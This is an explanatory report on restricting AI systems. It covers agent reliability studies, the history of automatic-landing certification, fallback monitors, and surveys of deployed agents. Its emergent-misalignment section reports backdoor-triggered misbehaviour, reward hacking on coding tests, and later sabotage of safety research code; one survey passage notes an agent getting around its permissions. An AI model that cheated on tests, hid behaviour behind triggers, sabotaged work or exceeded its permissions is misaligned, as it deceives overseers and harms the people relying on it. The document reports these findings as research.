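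So the kind of work matters a great deal, even when the models and task lengths are the same. On short jobs, however, agents did better at software than at documents. A manager can't tell how reliably an agent will do a task from how routine the task sounds. Khanal and colleagues also found that the most capable models were the most likely to collapse into incoherent behaviour, such as repeating the same actions in no sensible order, because they attempted more ambitious plans. This happened in up to 19% of runs. A stronger model may therefore need tighter limits on long jobs than a weaker one.

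### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

AI can be unreliable on simple tasks too. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

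The best five models on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On this stricter test, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the stricter test, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

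These results are better than they look, because Astra's mistakes must be concentrated in relatively few families. If it had the same 2.2% chance of a mistake on every answer, it would get all 16 right in only about 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. An older result from τ-bench, which Khanal and colleagues cite, shows the same pattern. GPT-4o completed 61% of retail customer service tasks on one try and 25% on all eight tries. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight.

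Like GPT-5's results on METR's tasks, this pattern favours giving a model only the work it always gets right. Here testers could partly predict which work that is, since visual errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and another 23% from miscounting objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. An insurer might reasonably trust such a model with a policy document before a photograph of a dented door, even though most clerks would find the photograph easier.

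The exam exaggerates how often models get everyday questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and the mistake would seem absurd to a person. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models. The raters did not have to answer the questions repeatedly, as the stricter test requires, so how they would have done on it is unknown.

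### A job of a million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made a fairly weak model extremely reliable by giving it very small tasks. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and failed almost every time with more.

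Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for one move at a time, each time giving it a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. They collected at least three answers for every move and accepted one only when it had appeared three more times than any other. They threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), because a long answer usually meant that the model had become confused. Answers above roughly that length were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

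The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes in a game this long. If its mistakes are independent, this kind of voting cuts the chance of any mistake in the whole game to about 0.1%. The voting also depended on keeping the pieces small. If each agent had to plan many moves at once, two answers would rarely match, and the cost of the extra attempts would grow exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

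The Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to divide, for several reasons:

- The researchers supplied a strategy that works from the first move to the last, so the model never had to plan.
- The position of the disks and the previous move contain everything an agent needs to know. It can start afresh on each move without losing anything.
- Each move has one right answer, and a program can tell whether two answers are the same.
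- The model's mistakes were mostly unrelated. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong twice.

Even here, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Most office work lacks several of these features. An insurer can't write down a strategy that covers every claim, and a clerk may remember a phone call that nobody added to the file. Two good letters to the same customer will also be worded differently, so a program can't count them as two votes for the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model would make mistakes too.

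In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested agents on a job that is harder to divide. An agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, discovering each one only when it reached the one before. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, always succeeded with two or four links, but only 13% of the time with 16. In separate tests of following a series of instructions, agents did worse when Mittal shortened their record of earlier steps. The models were older and the tasks artificial, but this last result suggests that dividing a job helps only if each piece comes with the information it needs.

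The million-step experiment is good evidence that narrow steps can make AI more reliable. It also raises a problem for restriction, because no person approved any of the million moves. Meyerson and colleagues hope that the same approach will eventually handle problems on the scale of organisations and societies. If it does, companies could use narrow steps to build a system with very broad autonomy, as Ngo expected would happen if Drexler's services were joined together.

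### Training a model to be narrow

In the experiments so far, a general model performed a narrow task. A more thorough restriction would be to build a model with no other abilities. Michaud and colleagues (2025) investigated two ways of doing this in *On the creation of narrow AI* and ran into difficulties with both.

The obvious way to build a narrow model is to train it only on the task it will do. In experiments on an artificial task, Michaud and colleagues found that a network sometimes had to train on a wide range of data to learn a narrow skill, because harder skills depended on easier ones. Varied data includes the easier skills on their own, and learning these first greatly speeds up learning the harder ones that combine them. By analogy, a model might learn to price repairs to a crumpled car door more easily if its training data also included undamaged doors, paint scratches and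 other kinds of metal. The model would then have broader abilities than its makers wanted.

The other way is to start with a large general model and remove the parts that the task doesn't need, which engineers call *pruning*. Skills often share parts of the network, so removing an unwanted skill can damage one the engineers want to keep. Michaud and colleagues tried to solve this with extra training that moves the desired skill into parts that engineers can separate, while making the model unlearn the rest.

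Narrow models can be very capable, as AlphaFold and AlphaGo are, but these results weaken the idea that a company can separate any useful ability it chooses from the rest of a general model's abilities. If a skill depends on broad knowledge, the company may have to use a general model and limit what it does through permissions and rules.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a general model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not warn the user. Afterwards, the model's output sometimes included dangerous advice or statements that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions unrelated to programming were of this kind, compared with none of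 the original model's answers.

Specialised training alone was not enough to cause this. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and a model trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class did not develop the problem either. This suggests that the model that developed it had learned more than a bad coding habit. Secretly giving people flawed code is malicious, and the model seems to have learned to be malicious as well as to write flawed code.

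The behaviour could also be hard to detect. In another version of the experiment, the assistant in the examples wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The trained model then gave disturbing answers only when that phrase appeared, so testers who didn't know the phrase could have approved the model.

Later researchers found the same effect with other subjects and smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were then misaligned. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, linked the effect to a pattern of activity inside the model associated with villainous characters. They largely reversed the misalignment by training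 the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

In those experiments, researchers chose the harmful examples deliberately, but a company could also cause the problem by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tests during training and later tried to sabotage code for a safety research project. As with the security class, the context of the act mattered. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour mostly did not spread.

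This matters to any company that builds a narrow product by training a general model further. Suppose an insurer trains a letter-writing assistant on ten years of its own letters, many of which mislead customers about what their policies cover. The assistant could learn to mislead people about other things, and a test that covered only insurance letters might miss it. Nobody has shown that this happens with ordinary business records, which are far less uniformly bad than the researchers' examples, but the insurer should still test the assistant outside its intended task. The risk doesn't apply to a small network that can only estimate repair prices from photographs, because it has no wider behaviour to corrupt.

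### A narrow system in breast cancer screening

Gommers and colleagues (2026) tested a narrow system in breast cancer screening, where mistakes can be fatal. Their paper in The Lancet, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*, gives the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two nearly equal groups. In one group, two radiologists examined each woman's X-rays, the usual practice. In the other, software first scored each woman's scans from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists examined the scans with the highest score, and one examined the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans.

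| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using the software found more cancers without raising more false alarms. They also had less work. Earlier results from the trial had shown 44% fewer readings, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer, a cancer news site.

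Cancers diagnosed between screenings are especially important because they include tumours that the radiologists missed and tumours that grew quickly. The group with AI had 12% fewer of them, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the software made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse by this measure, but it did not establish that the software reduces the number of these cancers.

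The larger number of cancers found at screening is also hard to interpret. The group with AI had 420 cancers in all, 65 more than the other group, although random assignment should have made the amount of disease about equal in both. Some of the difference is probably due to cancers that radiologists will not find in the other group until the next screening. Finding such cancers earlier could save lives. Other cancers might have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and the women were treated unnecessarily. The trial did not run long enough to show whether fewer women died.

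Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because it comes from a randomized comparison involving real patients and doctors. It shows that a narrow system can be very useful without taking over the decision. It cannot show that the system was useful because it was restricted, since neither group used a more general or more autonomous system. The trial also can't separate the effects of three restrictions: the software's makers had trained it for one task, the hospitals used it only for screening, and a radiologist examined every scan.

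### Real users and incentives

Laboratory tests can show whether a limit works when nobody tries to get around it. The simulated customers in τ-bench have no money at stake, and Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attempts to trick the agent. Real customers share tricks, so if one passenger discovers that a certain story gets a refund, thousands of others may try it within a week. An agent that was very consistent in testing will keep granting those refunds.

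These benchmarks also leave out the person who is supposed to catch mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that systems with more autonomy meet higher standards of reliability. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone. That is reasonable if someone reads the assistant's work carefully, but running the model five times on each task doesn't test whether anyone does.

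Companies also have reasons to change the conditions that researchers held fixed. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise their reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use a high score to justify deploying an agent too early. A seller whose contracts depend on a consistency score would have an obvious motive to inflate it, and a buyer who wants to cut staff would have a motive to use a high score to justify early deployment.

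The Swedish trial included real professionals, but it also fixed how they used the software. Once a hospital has cut its readings by 44%, it might consider having no radiologist read the lowest-risk scans. The savings would be easy to calculate, but the number of missed cancers would be hard to estimate because radiologists read the scans in every group of the trial.

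## Engineering records: automatic landing and other certified systems

In the 1960s, airlines had to decide, much as the hospital did, whether to let a machine land passenger planes in fog too thick for the pilots to check the landing. They allowed this only after British engineers had spent more than two decades getting the risk below a stated numerical limit.

The British government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit at the end of the Second World War, after bomber crews had come home to find all their airfields fogged in. In *Automatic Blind Landing*, an early article on the unit's plans, Taylor warned that the project was long-term and would not change what pilots could use in the next few years. The unit demonstrated an automatic landing in 1950 and had made more than 2,000 by October 1958. Yet in 1963, Stewart's *Fog Landings for Airliners* described a day when fog and snow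 stopped the airlines at London Airport while a test aircraft landed itself. Regulators did not approve British European Airways' Trident airliner for landings in dense fog until 1972.

Most of the work in between went into making the system safe enough and showing that it was. The method that came out of it, which engineers now use in many industries, has seven steps:

1. Define the task and the conditions in which the system may do it.
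2. Rank the possible failures by how much harm they would do.
3. Give each failure a maximum probability.
4. Design the system so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.
5. Monitor the system while it runs.
6. Fall back to a safe state when the monitor finds a fault.
7. Reassess the system after any change.

### How much fog

The task was to follow a radio beam to the runway, raise the nose just before touchdown (the *flare*) and keep straight along the ground. The main condition was visibility. In 1965 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, adopted categories that divided fog into stages:

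| Category | Height by which the pilot must see the runway or abandon the landing | Minimum visibility along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 800 metres |
| II | 100 feet | 400 metres |
| IIIA | None | 200 metres |
| IIIB | None | 50 metres |
| IIIC | None | None |

Regulators have since lowered some of the visibility figures. The categories apply to the airport and the crew as well as the aircraft, so a certified autopilot is not enough for a low-visibility landing if the airport's radio beam is poor.

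The operating domain also had a wind limit. Regulators cleared the Super VC10, a long-range airliner, to land itself in winds of up to 25 knots, which covered more than 98% of the winds at Heathrow. Lumsden reports in *Autoland Development for the VC10* that test crews had landed it successfully in headwinds of 30 knots and crosswinds of 28. The engineers therefore had evidence of how the system would perform if a gust slightly exceeded the limit.

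These limits cost money. When fog settled on Heathrow in December 2006, most airlines there had aircraft that could land automatically, but each one had to move well clear of the runway before the next could rely on the radio beam. The airport's capacity fell from about 60 landings an hour to 30.

### One in ten million

Britain's Air Registration Board, which set airworthiness standards, required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be below one in ten million. Airliners of the period had roughly one fatal landing accident per million landings, and the usual explanation for the requirement is that the engineers wanted the automatic system to be ten times safer, so that it would add little to the existing risk.

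Modern regulators derive their strictest target in a similar way, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on certifying large aeroplanes. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. A new design should therefore have no more than one serious accident caused by system faults per ten million flight hours. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and they divided the allowance equally among them, so each may occur no more than once per billion flight hours.

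Less serious failures can happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

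The ranking depends on assumptions about how pilots will react to a failure, which proved badly wrong for the Boeing 737 MAX.

Factories, railways and chemical plants have a comparable scale, the *safety integrity levels* (SIL) of the international standard IEC 61508. It has one set of numbers for equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency valve, and another for equipment that works continuously:

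| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the plant's owner will accept one explosion in 20,000 years. The emergency valve may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

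These probabilities suit parts that wear out, which software doesn't. For software, the higher levels instead require more rigorous development, with more independent reviews, more thorough tests and records linking each requirement to the code that meets it. Level A software has passed the strictest checks, but nobody has measured its failure rate at one in a billion hours, because that would take far too much testing.

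Both scales also limit the rate of failure but not how often people use the system. Howard noted in *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier* that the fatal accident rate of large jets had barely changed in more than 15 years, and that a growing fleet would need a lower rate to have fewer accidents. Software can reach far more people than an airliner. If an AI service handled 100 million requests a day and failed on one in ten million, it would fail ten times a day.

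### Channels that vote

The unit's early system had a single channel, with one set of instruments and one computer steering the aircraft. *Blind Landing*, a 1959 paper by the unit's superintendent, Charnley, reported that the system already landed more precisely than a human pilot. But one broken part could still cause a crash.

The Trident had three channels, and if one disagreed with the other two, the system disconnected it. If each channel fails independently with probability *q* during a landing, the system loses two of its three channels in about 3*q*² of landings. To keep that below one in ten million, *q* has to be below about 1 in 5,500. Engineers could test a channel to that standard with about 16,500 failure-free landings, while a channel that had to meet the target alone would need 30 million.

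The calculation no longer holds if the channels fail together. If one channel failure in a thousand disabled all three, those shared failures alone would occur about once in 5.5 million landings, almost twice the permitted rate. Engineers therefore put much of their effort into keeping the channels separate. The VC10 had two autopilots, each with its own monitoring, power supply and wiring. Even so, Lumsden writes that the second autopilot was often slightly out of step when the first disconnected, and the jolt of the changeover disconnected the second too.

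Voting worked for automatic landing because most faults were broken parts, and parts in separate channels usually break at different times. Voting protects much less against a design mistake, because every channel shares it.

### When the pilot can take over

The safe response to a fault changes during a landing. High on the approach, the aircraft can climb away and try again. In Category II, the pilots can see the runway from 100 feet, so the autopilot can disconnect and leave the landing to them. In the worst fog, they may see nothing useful, so the system has to keep working after the fault and complete the landing. This is why the VC10 needed its second autopilot for Category III but not for Category II.

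American officials at first preferred to keep the pilot in control and provide better instruments. But accidents in Britain had shown how easily a pilot in fog could misread a few dim lights while flying the aircraft. After testing the British system in 1961, the American regulator came to support full automation. (Decades later, displays projected in front of the pilot's eyes made manual landings possible in similar fog.) Automatic landing is very narrow, but it is highly autonomous for the few seconds that matter most, so, like a self-driving car, it isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

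Airlines introduced this autonomy in stages. At first, pilots let the autopilot control only the flare, and only in clear weather, while they steered and stood ready to disconnect it. According to a pilots' forum thread, *Trident autoland*, one Trident had made about 1,500 of these landings before it landed in thick fog at Heathrow in November 1966. MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* calls that the first genuinely blind landing. Approval for Category II followed in 1968, for IIIA in 1972 and for IIIB in 1975.

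By 1980, Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service. Even if none ended in a fatal accident, that record shows only that the fatal accident rate was below about 1 in 17,000 landings. The case for a rate of 1 in 10 million rested mostly on calculation. Engineers combined the failure rates of individual parts and ran large numbers of simulated landings. For the VC10, they used test flights mainly to check the simulations.

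The engineers also had to reassess the system when something changed. The third VC10 they tested floated too far down the runway before touching down, although it was the same type as the others. They reprogrammed the flare computer to allow for differences between individual aircraft and then repeated the flight tests.

The VC10's system still failed commercially. British Airways gave it up in 1973 because it disconnected too often when nothing dangerous was wrong, and the aircraft flew mainly to places with little fog. Airways' *World's First Automatic Landing* reports that inaccurate flares by the Trident's system led to hard landings, which caused metal fatigue in the spars of many aircraft. A target that counted fatal landing accidents did not measure this damage, which built up over years.

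### A simple controller in reserve

Voting needs several systems that are each fairly reliable. Another arrangement lets the main system be complex and unverified, as long as a simple, verified one can take over in time. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a backup based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

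The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a learned model steers a drone at 20 metres per second near an airport fence, and the simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The drone needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the position every half second, the drone may travel another 10 metres before the monitor reacts. The monitor must therefore switch at least 60 metres from the fence, plus a margin for wind and measurement errors. Engineers can verify this rule without understanding the learned model.

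Thales, a French aerospace company, has built a drone whose neural network follows a moving car by choosing a direction and a turning radius once a second. Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation* reports that the integrity of such an AI system is below 99%, far short of what aviation requires. If that means it fails more than once in a hundred uses, it could not be rated above safety integrity level (SIL) 1. But a direction and a radius describe a curve, and a short conventional program can check whether that curve crosses a forbidden area.

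The protection covers only what the monitor checks. The drone will stay out of the airport, but it may lose the car or circle pointlessly until its battery runs low. The arrangement also needs a fallback that is safe from wherever the drone is.

### Regulators and learned models

Software certification depends on a trail from requirement to code, which a learned model removes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) identifies this problem in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, noting that systems that gain their abilities by learning lack the engineering principles that guide traditional design. The roadmap favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. It also distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in use, which inspectors would have to keep re-examining.

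In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by the role humans play. Level 0 only gathers and analyses information, Level 1 assists people, Level 2 takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA says applicants should declare the conditions in which the system will work, show that their data represent those conditions, and monitor performance after deployment. It adds that using AI cannot be a reason to lower safety expectations.

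EASA published its first proposed AI rules, covering Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. They provide technical guidance for meeting the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). The rules leave generative AI for later. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that they also encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

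In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that goes beyond Level 2 to cover Level 3 and reinforcement learning, including operations with nobody present. The paper is not a rule, but it suggests that EASA is addressing assistance first and full automation later, much as happened with automatic landing.

The detailed engineering standard, which the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on together since 2019, is narrower still. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation of the draft, limited the first version to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed. It also excluded components that need an assurance level stricter than C, so developers could not use the standard to give a learned model sole control of a landing in fog. Such a model could still have a lesser role in a critical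 system if independent conventional parts protected against its errors.

Even this limited standard has been slow to arrive. The first formal ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE moved its publication target from the end of 2025 to June 2026, but a copy of its working-group page from the end of July still listed the standard as a draft. A later list, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for a separate report on reinforcement learning.

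### A network small enough to verify

Engineers can sometimes prove facts about a learned model directly. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. The original version looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers had trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks took up less than three megabytes.

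Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network has 300 artificial neurons between its inputs and outputs. Each neuron passes on a positive signal unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For any given combination of neurons at zero, the whole network reduces to simple linear equations, but 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 combinations.

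Katz and colleagues wrote a program that rules out most combinations without trying each one. They gave it a requirement, such as that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The program then searched for an input that broke the requirement. If none exists, the requirement holds for every input in those ranges, including those nobody has tested.

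The researchers proved several requirements this way. Other searches ran out of time, and some found inputs that broke the requirement, which is useful to know before a drone flies. The proofs cover only single pieces of advice, assume that the sensors are right, and don't cover requirements that nobody thought to write down, so they don't show that two aircraft will never collide. The proofs are still much stronger evidence than a test score, and they were possible because the task was so narrow.

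### What carries over to language models

An insurer could follow much of this method with a language model that handles car claims. Ranking failures by severity works as well here as in aviation. A clumsy sentence is minor, a wrongly refused claim is major, and emptying the company's account would be catastrophic for the business. The insurer can then set a maximum rate for each kind of failure.

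It can also prevent the worst failures with a simple controller. A short program outside the model could block any payment that is above $500 or goes to an account that does not belong to the claimant, and send the claim to a clerk. Stopping is safer here than in an aircraft 50 feet above a runway, because a claim can usually wait until the next day.

Checking the model's letters is much harder because nobody can write "this letter does not mislead the customer" as a formula about words. Both a verifier and a simple monitor would need such a formula. Katz and colleagues could write "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on five numbers, which let them check the collision networks even though those accept infinitely many inputs. The insurer cannot list every possible input either, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words. Language models are also vastly larger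 than the 300-neuron collision networks.

Redundancy also transfers poorly to language models. Three copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, like three autopilots with the same design fault.

The last step, reassessment, may be the hardest to keep up. An aircraft maker decides when its autopilot changes, but an insurer that rents a model over the internet depends on a supplier that may alter or withdraw it. EASA lists model updates among the changes to which AI systems may be sensitive. The insurer can ask for a fixed version, but suppliers eventually retire old ones. For modest work, it can repeat its test of 3,000 letters after each change, or 36,000 letters a year if the model changes every month. Retesting every month for very rare failures would be impractical.

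EASA offers a way to reduce this burden. A tool may not need formal approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, whereas a tool that people rely on without such checks needs approval in proportion to the risk. A clerk who reads every letter against the claim file might meet the first condition. But EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic. A clerk who signs 200 letters a day may not realistically be able to check each one against the file.

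## Surveys and records of AI agents at work

By 2025, companies in many industries had given everyday work to AI agents, so researchers could study how much freedom those agents had. Surveys and usage logs show what companies choose when their own money is at stake, and whether a reviewer with a heavy workload, such as a clerk who signs 200 letters a day, is likely to notice a mistake. They can't show the effects of restricting agents, because the companies decided for themselves whether to do so rather than being assigned at random.

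### Agents in production

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, describe agents already serving real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Eighty-six of the survey responses concerned systems in full use or in a pilot.

Among these agents, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 agents in the interviews, 16 followed a sequence of tasks that their developers had set in advance. Only one could explore freely, and it worked in a sealed-off copy of the company's software. When asked how their teams judged whether an agent's output was correct, 74% of those who answered said they relied on people, often alongside automatic checks.

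The teams restricted their agents in several ways:

| Restriction | How teams used it |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | An agent diagnoses faults in online services and proposes a repair, but an engineer carries it out |
| A sealed-off copy | An agent updates old code in a copy of the system, and the changes reach the real system only after passing automatic tests |
| An intermediate layer | An agent can use only simplified functions that the team wrote for it |
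| The user's own permissions | An agent can open only the files that the employee using it may open |
| A fixed sequence | Developers choose the order of the tasks, and the agent decides how to do each one |
| Approval at critical steps | An agent that serves outside customers waits for a person before certain actions |
| Internal use first | Employees use the agent before customers do, so that colleagues can catch its mistakes |

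Six of the 20 teams limited their agents to read-only access, the most common security measure. One team gave its agent the same permissions as its users, but reported that the agent could sometimes get around them because tools and documents had conflicting settings.

The teams set these limits mainly to keep their agents reliable, knowingly giving up some of what the agents could do. When asked to rank their difficulties, 38% of respondents put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, while only 3% put governance first.

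Waiting for a person also caused these teams little trouble. Two-thirds of respondents could accept response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 agents in the interviews could work in the background. Gwern's argument that human approval holds everything up is weaker when an agent prepares work overnight and an employee reads it in the morning. But the employee's time still costs money, so companies have a reason to check less often.

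### An agent that prepares insurance approvals

One of the 20 agents helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a patient's treatment. It works as follows:

1. The agent looks up what the patient's policy covers.
2. It reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary.
3. It identifies risks in the case.
4. A language model scores how much confidence each answer deserves.
5. Experts review the answers with low scores, along with a random sample of those with high scores.

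The agent decides how to carry out each of its three tasks, but it can't change their order or add a fourth. The last two steps are a form of abstention.

The random sample matters because an answer can score highly and still be wrong. Suppose the agent produces 10,000 high-scoring answers a month, 1% of them are wrong, and experts check one answer in 20. The experts will see about five of the 100 errors. That gives the team a rough idea of how often the agent fails, but the other 95 or so errors go through.

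Without these reviews, the team would learn of a mistake only when it cost money or delayed a patient's approval. A team with a coding agent, by contrast, can find many errors within minutes by running the program's tests. Pan and colleagues found that teams in regulated fields such as insurance also had to pay experts to spend months building test cases, because no public data existed.

### Who took part

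Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through their own professional networks and at events for people who build agents. The teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas, and each company decided whether its staff could be interviewed. Every survey question was optional. The 68% figure comes from 60 answers, and the 74% figure from only 31. Even if the 60 answers had come from a random sample, the true share for the 68% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%.

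The researchers also chose to study agents that had reached real users, so they would have missed similarly restricted agents that companies had abandoned, even if there were many. The study therefore shows that restriction was common among agents in use, but not that it made them succeed.

Models have also improved greatly since the interviews, when several of the teams were using Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3. A team that limited its agent to 10 steps in 2025 because the agent kept getting lost might not need that limit now.

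### What managers said in 2026

Agents spread further in 2026, mainly at large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the results of an annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling up its use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

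The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, interviewed practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries. According to its report *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, published in September, none of the 25 organisations gave agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a checkpoint, where a person had to approve the next stage. The organisations mostly used agents for structured work where they could check the results and contain or reverse errors.

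The sample was small and uneven. According to *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, the researchers approached 74 organisations, and nine of the 25 that took part were Japanese. "No unrestricted autonomy" is also a weak standard, because an agent could run an insurer's whole claims department and still meet it if a person had to approve payments above $10,000.

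Other surveys found tighter limits. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that all the wholesalers surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look up information but not act on it. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, of 1,100 developers and technology workers. Respondents' use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, but most of their organisations still limited the agents' autonomy.

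A larger survey seems to contradict these results. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% said that their AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or could finish whole processes without human approval.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the surveys counted. The five kinds of AI included predictive analytics and older office automation, such as software that copies figures from one form to another. Such a program can be very narrow and still run for years without anyone approving its work. The survey therefore mixes systems that follow fixed rules with agents that make plans. A company could truthfully tell one researcher that its AI acts without review and another that it restricts its AI to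 a few simple tasks.

Of the managers in Pogorelec's article, 87% said their company needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 45% believed their staff used its output without checking it. These figures reflect what managers believe, and many would have no way to know how carefully an employee reads a letter before approving it.

### What usage logs show

AI companies can observe some of this behaviour directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from products that customers built on its models. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user.

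The longest runs, however, were growing quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest one in a thousand runs rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models can't fully explain the increase. Users may have been learning to trust the agent, or giving it more ambitious work. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users were arriving.

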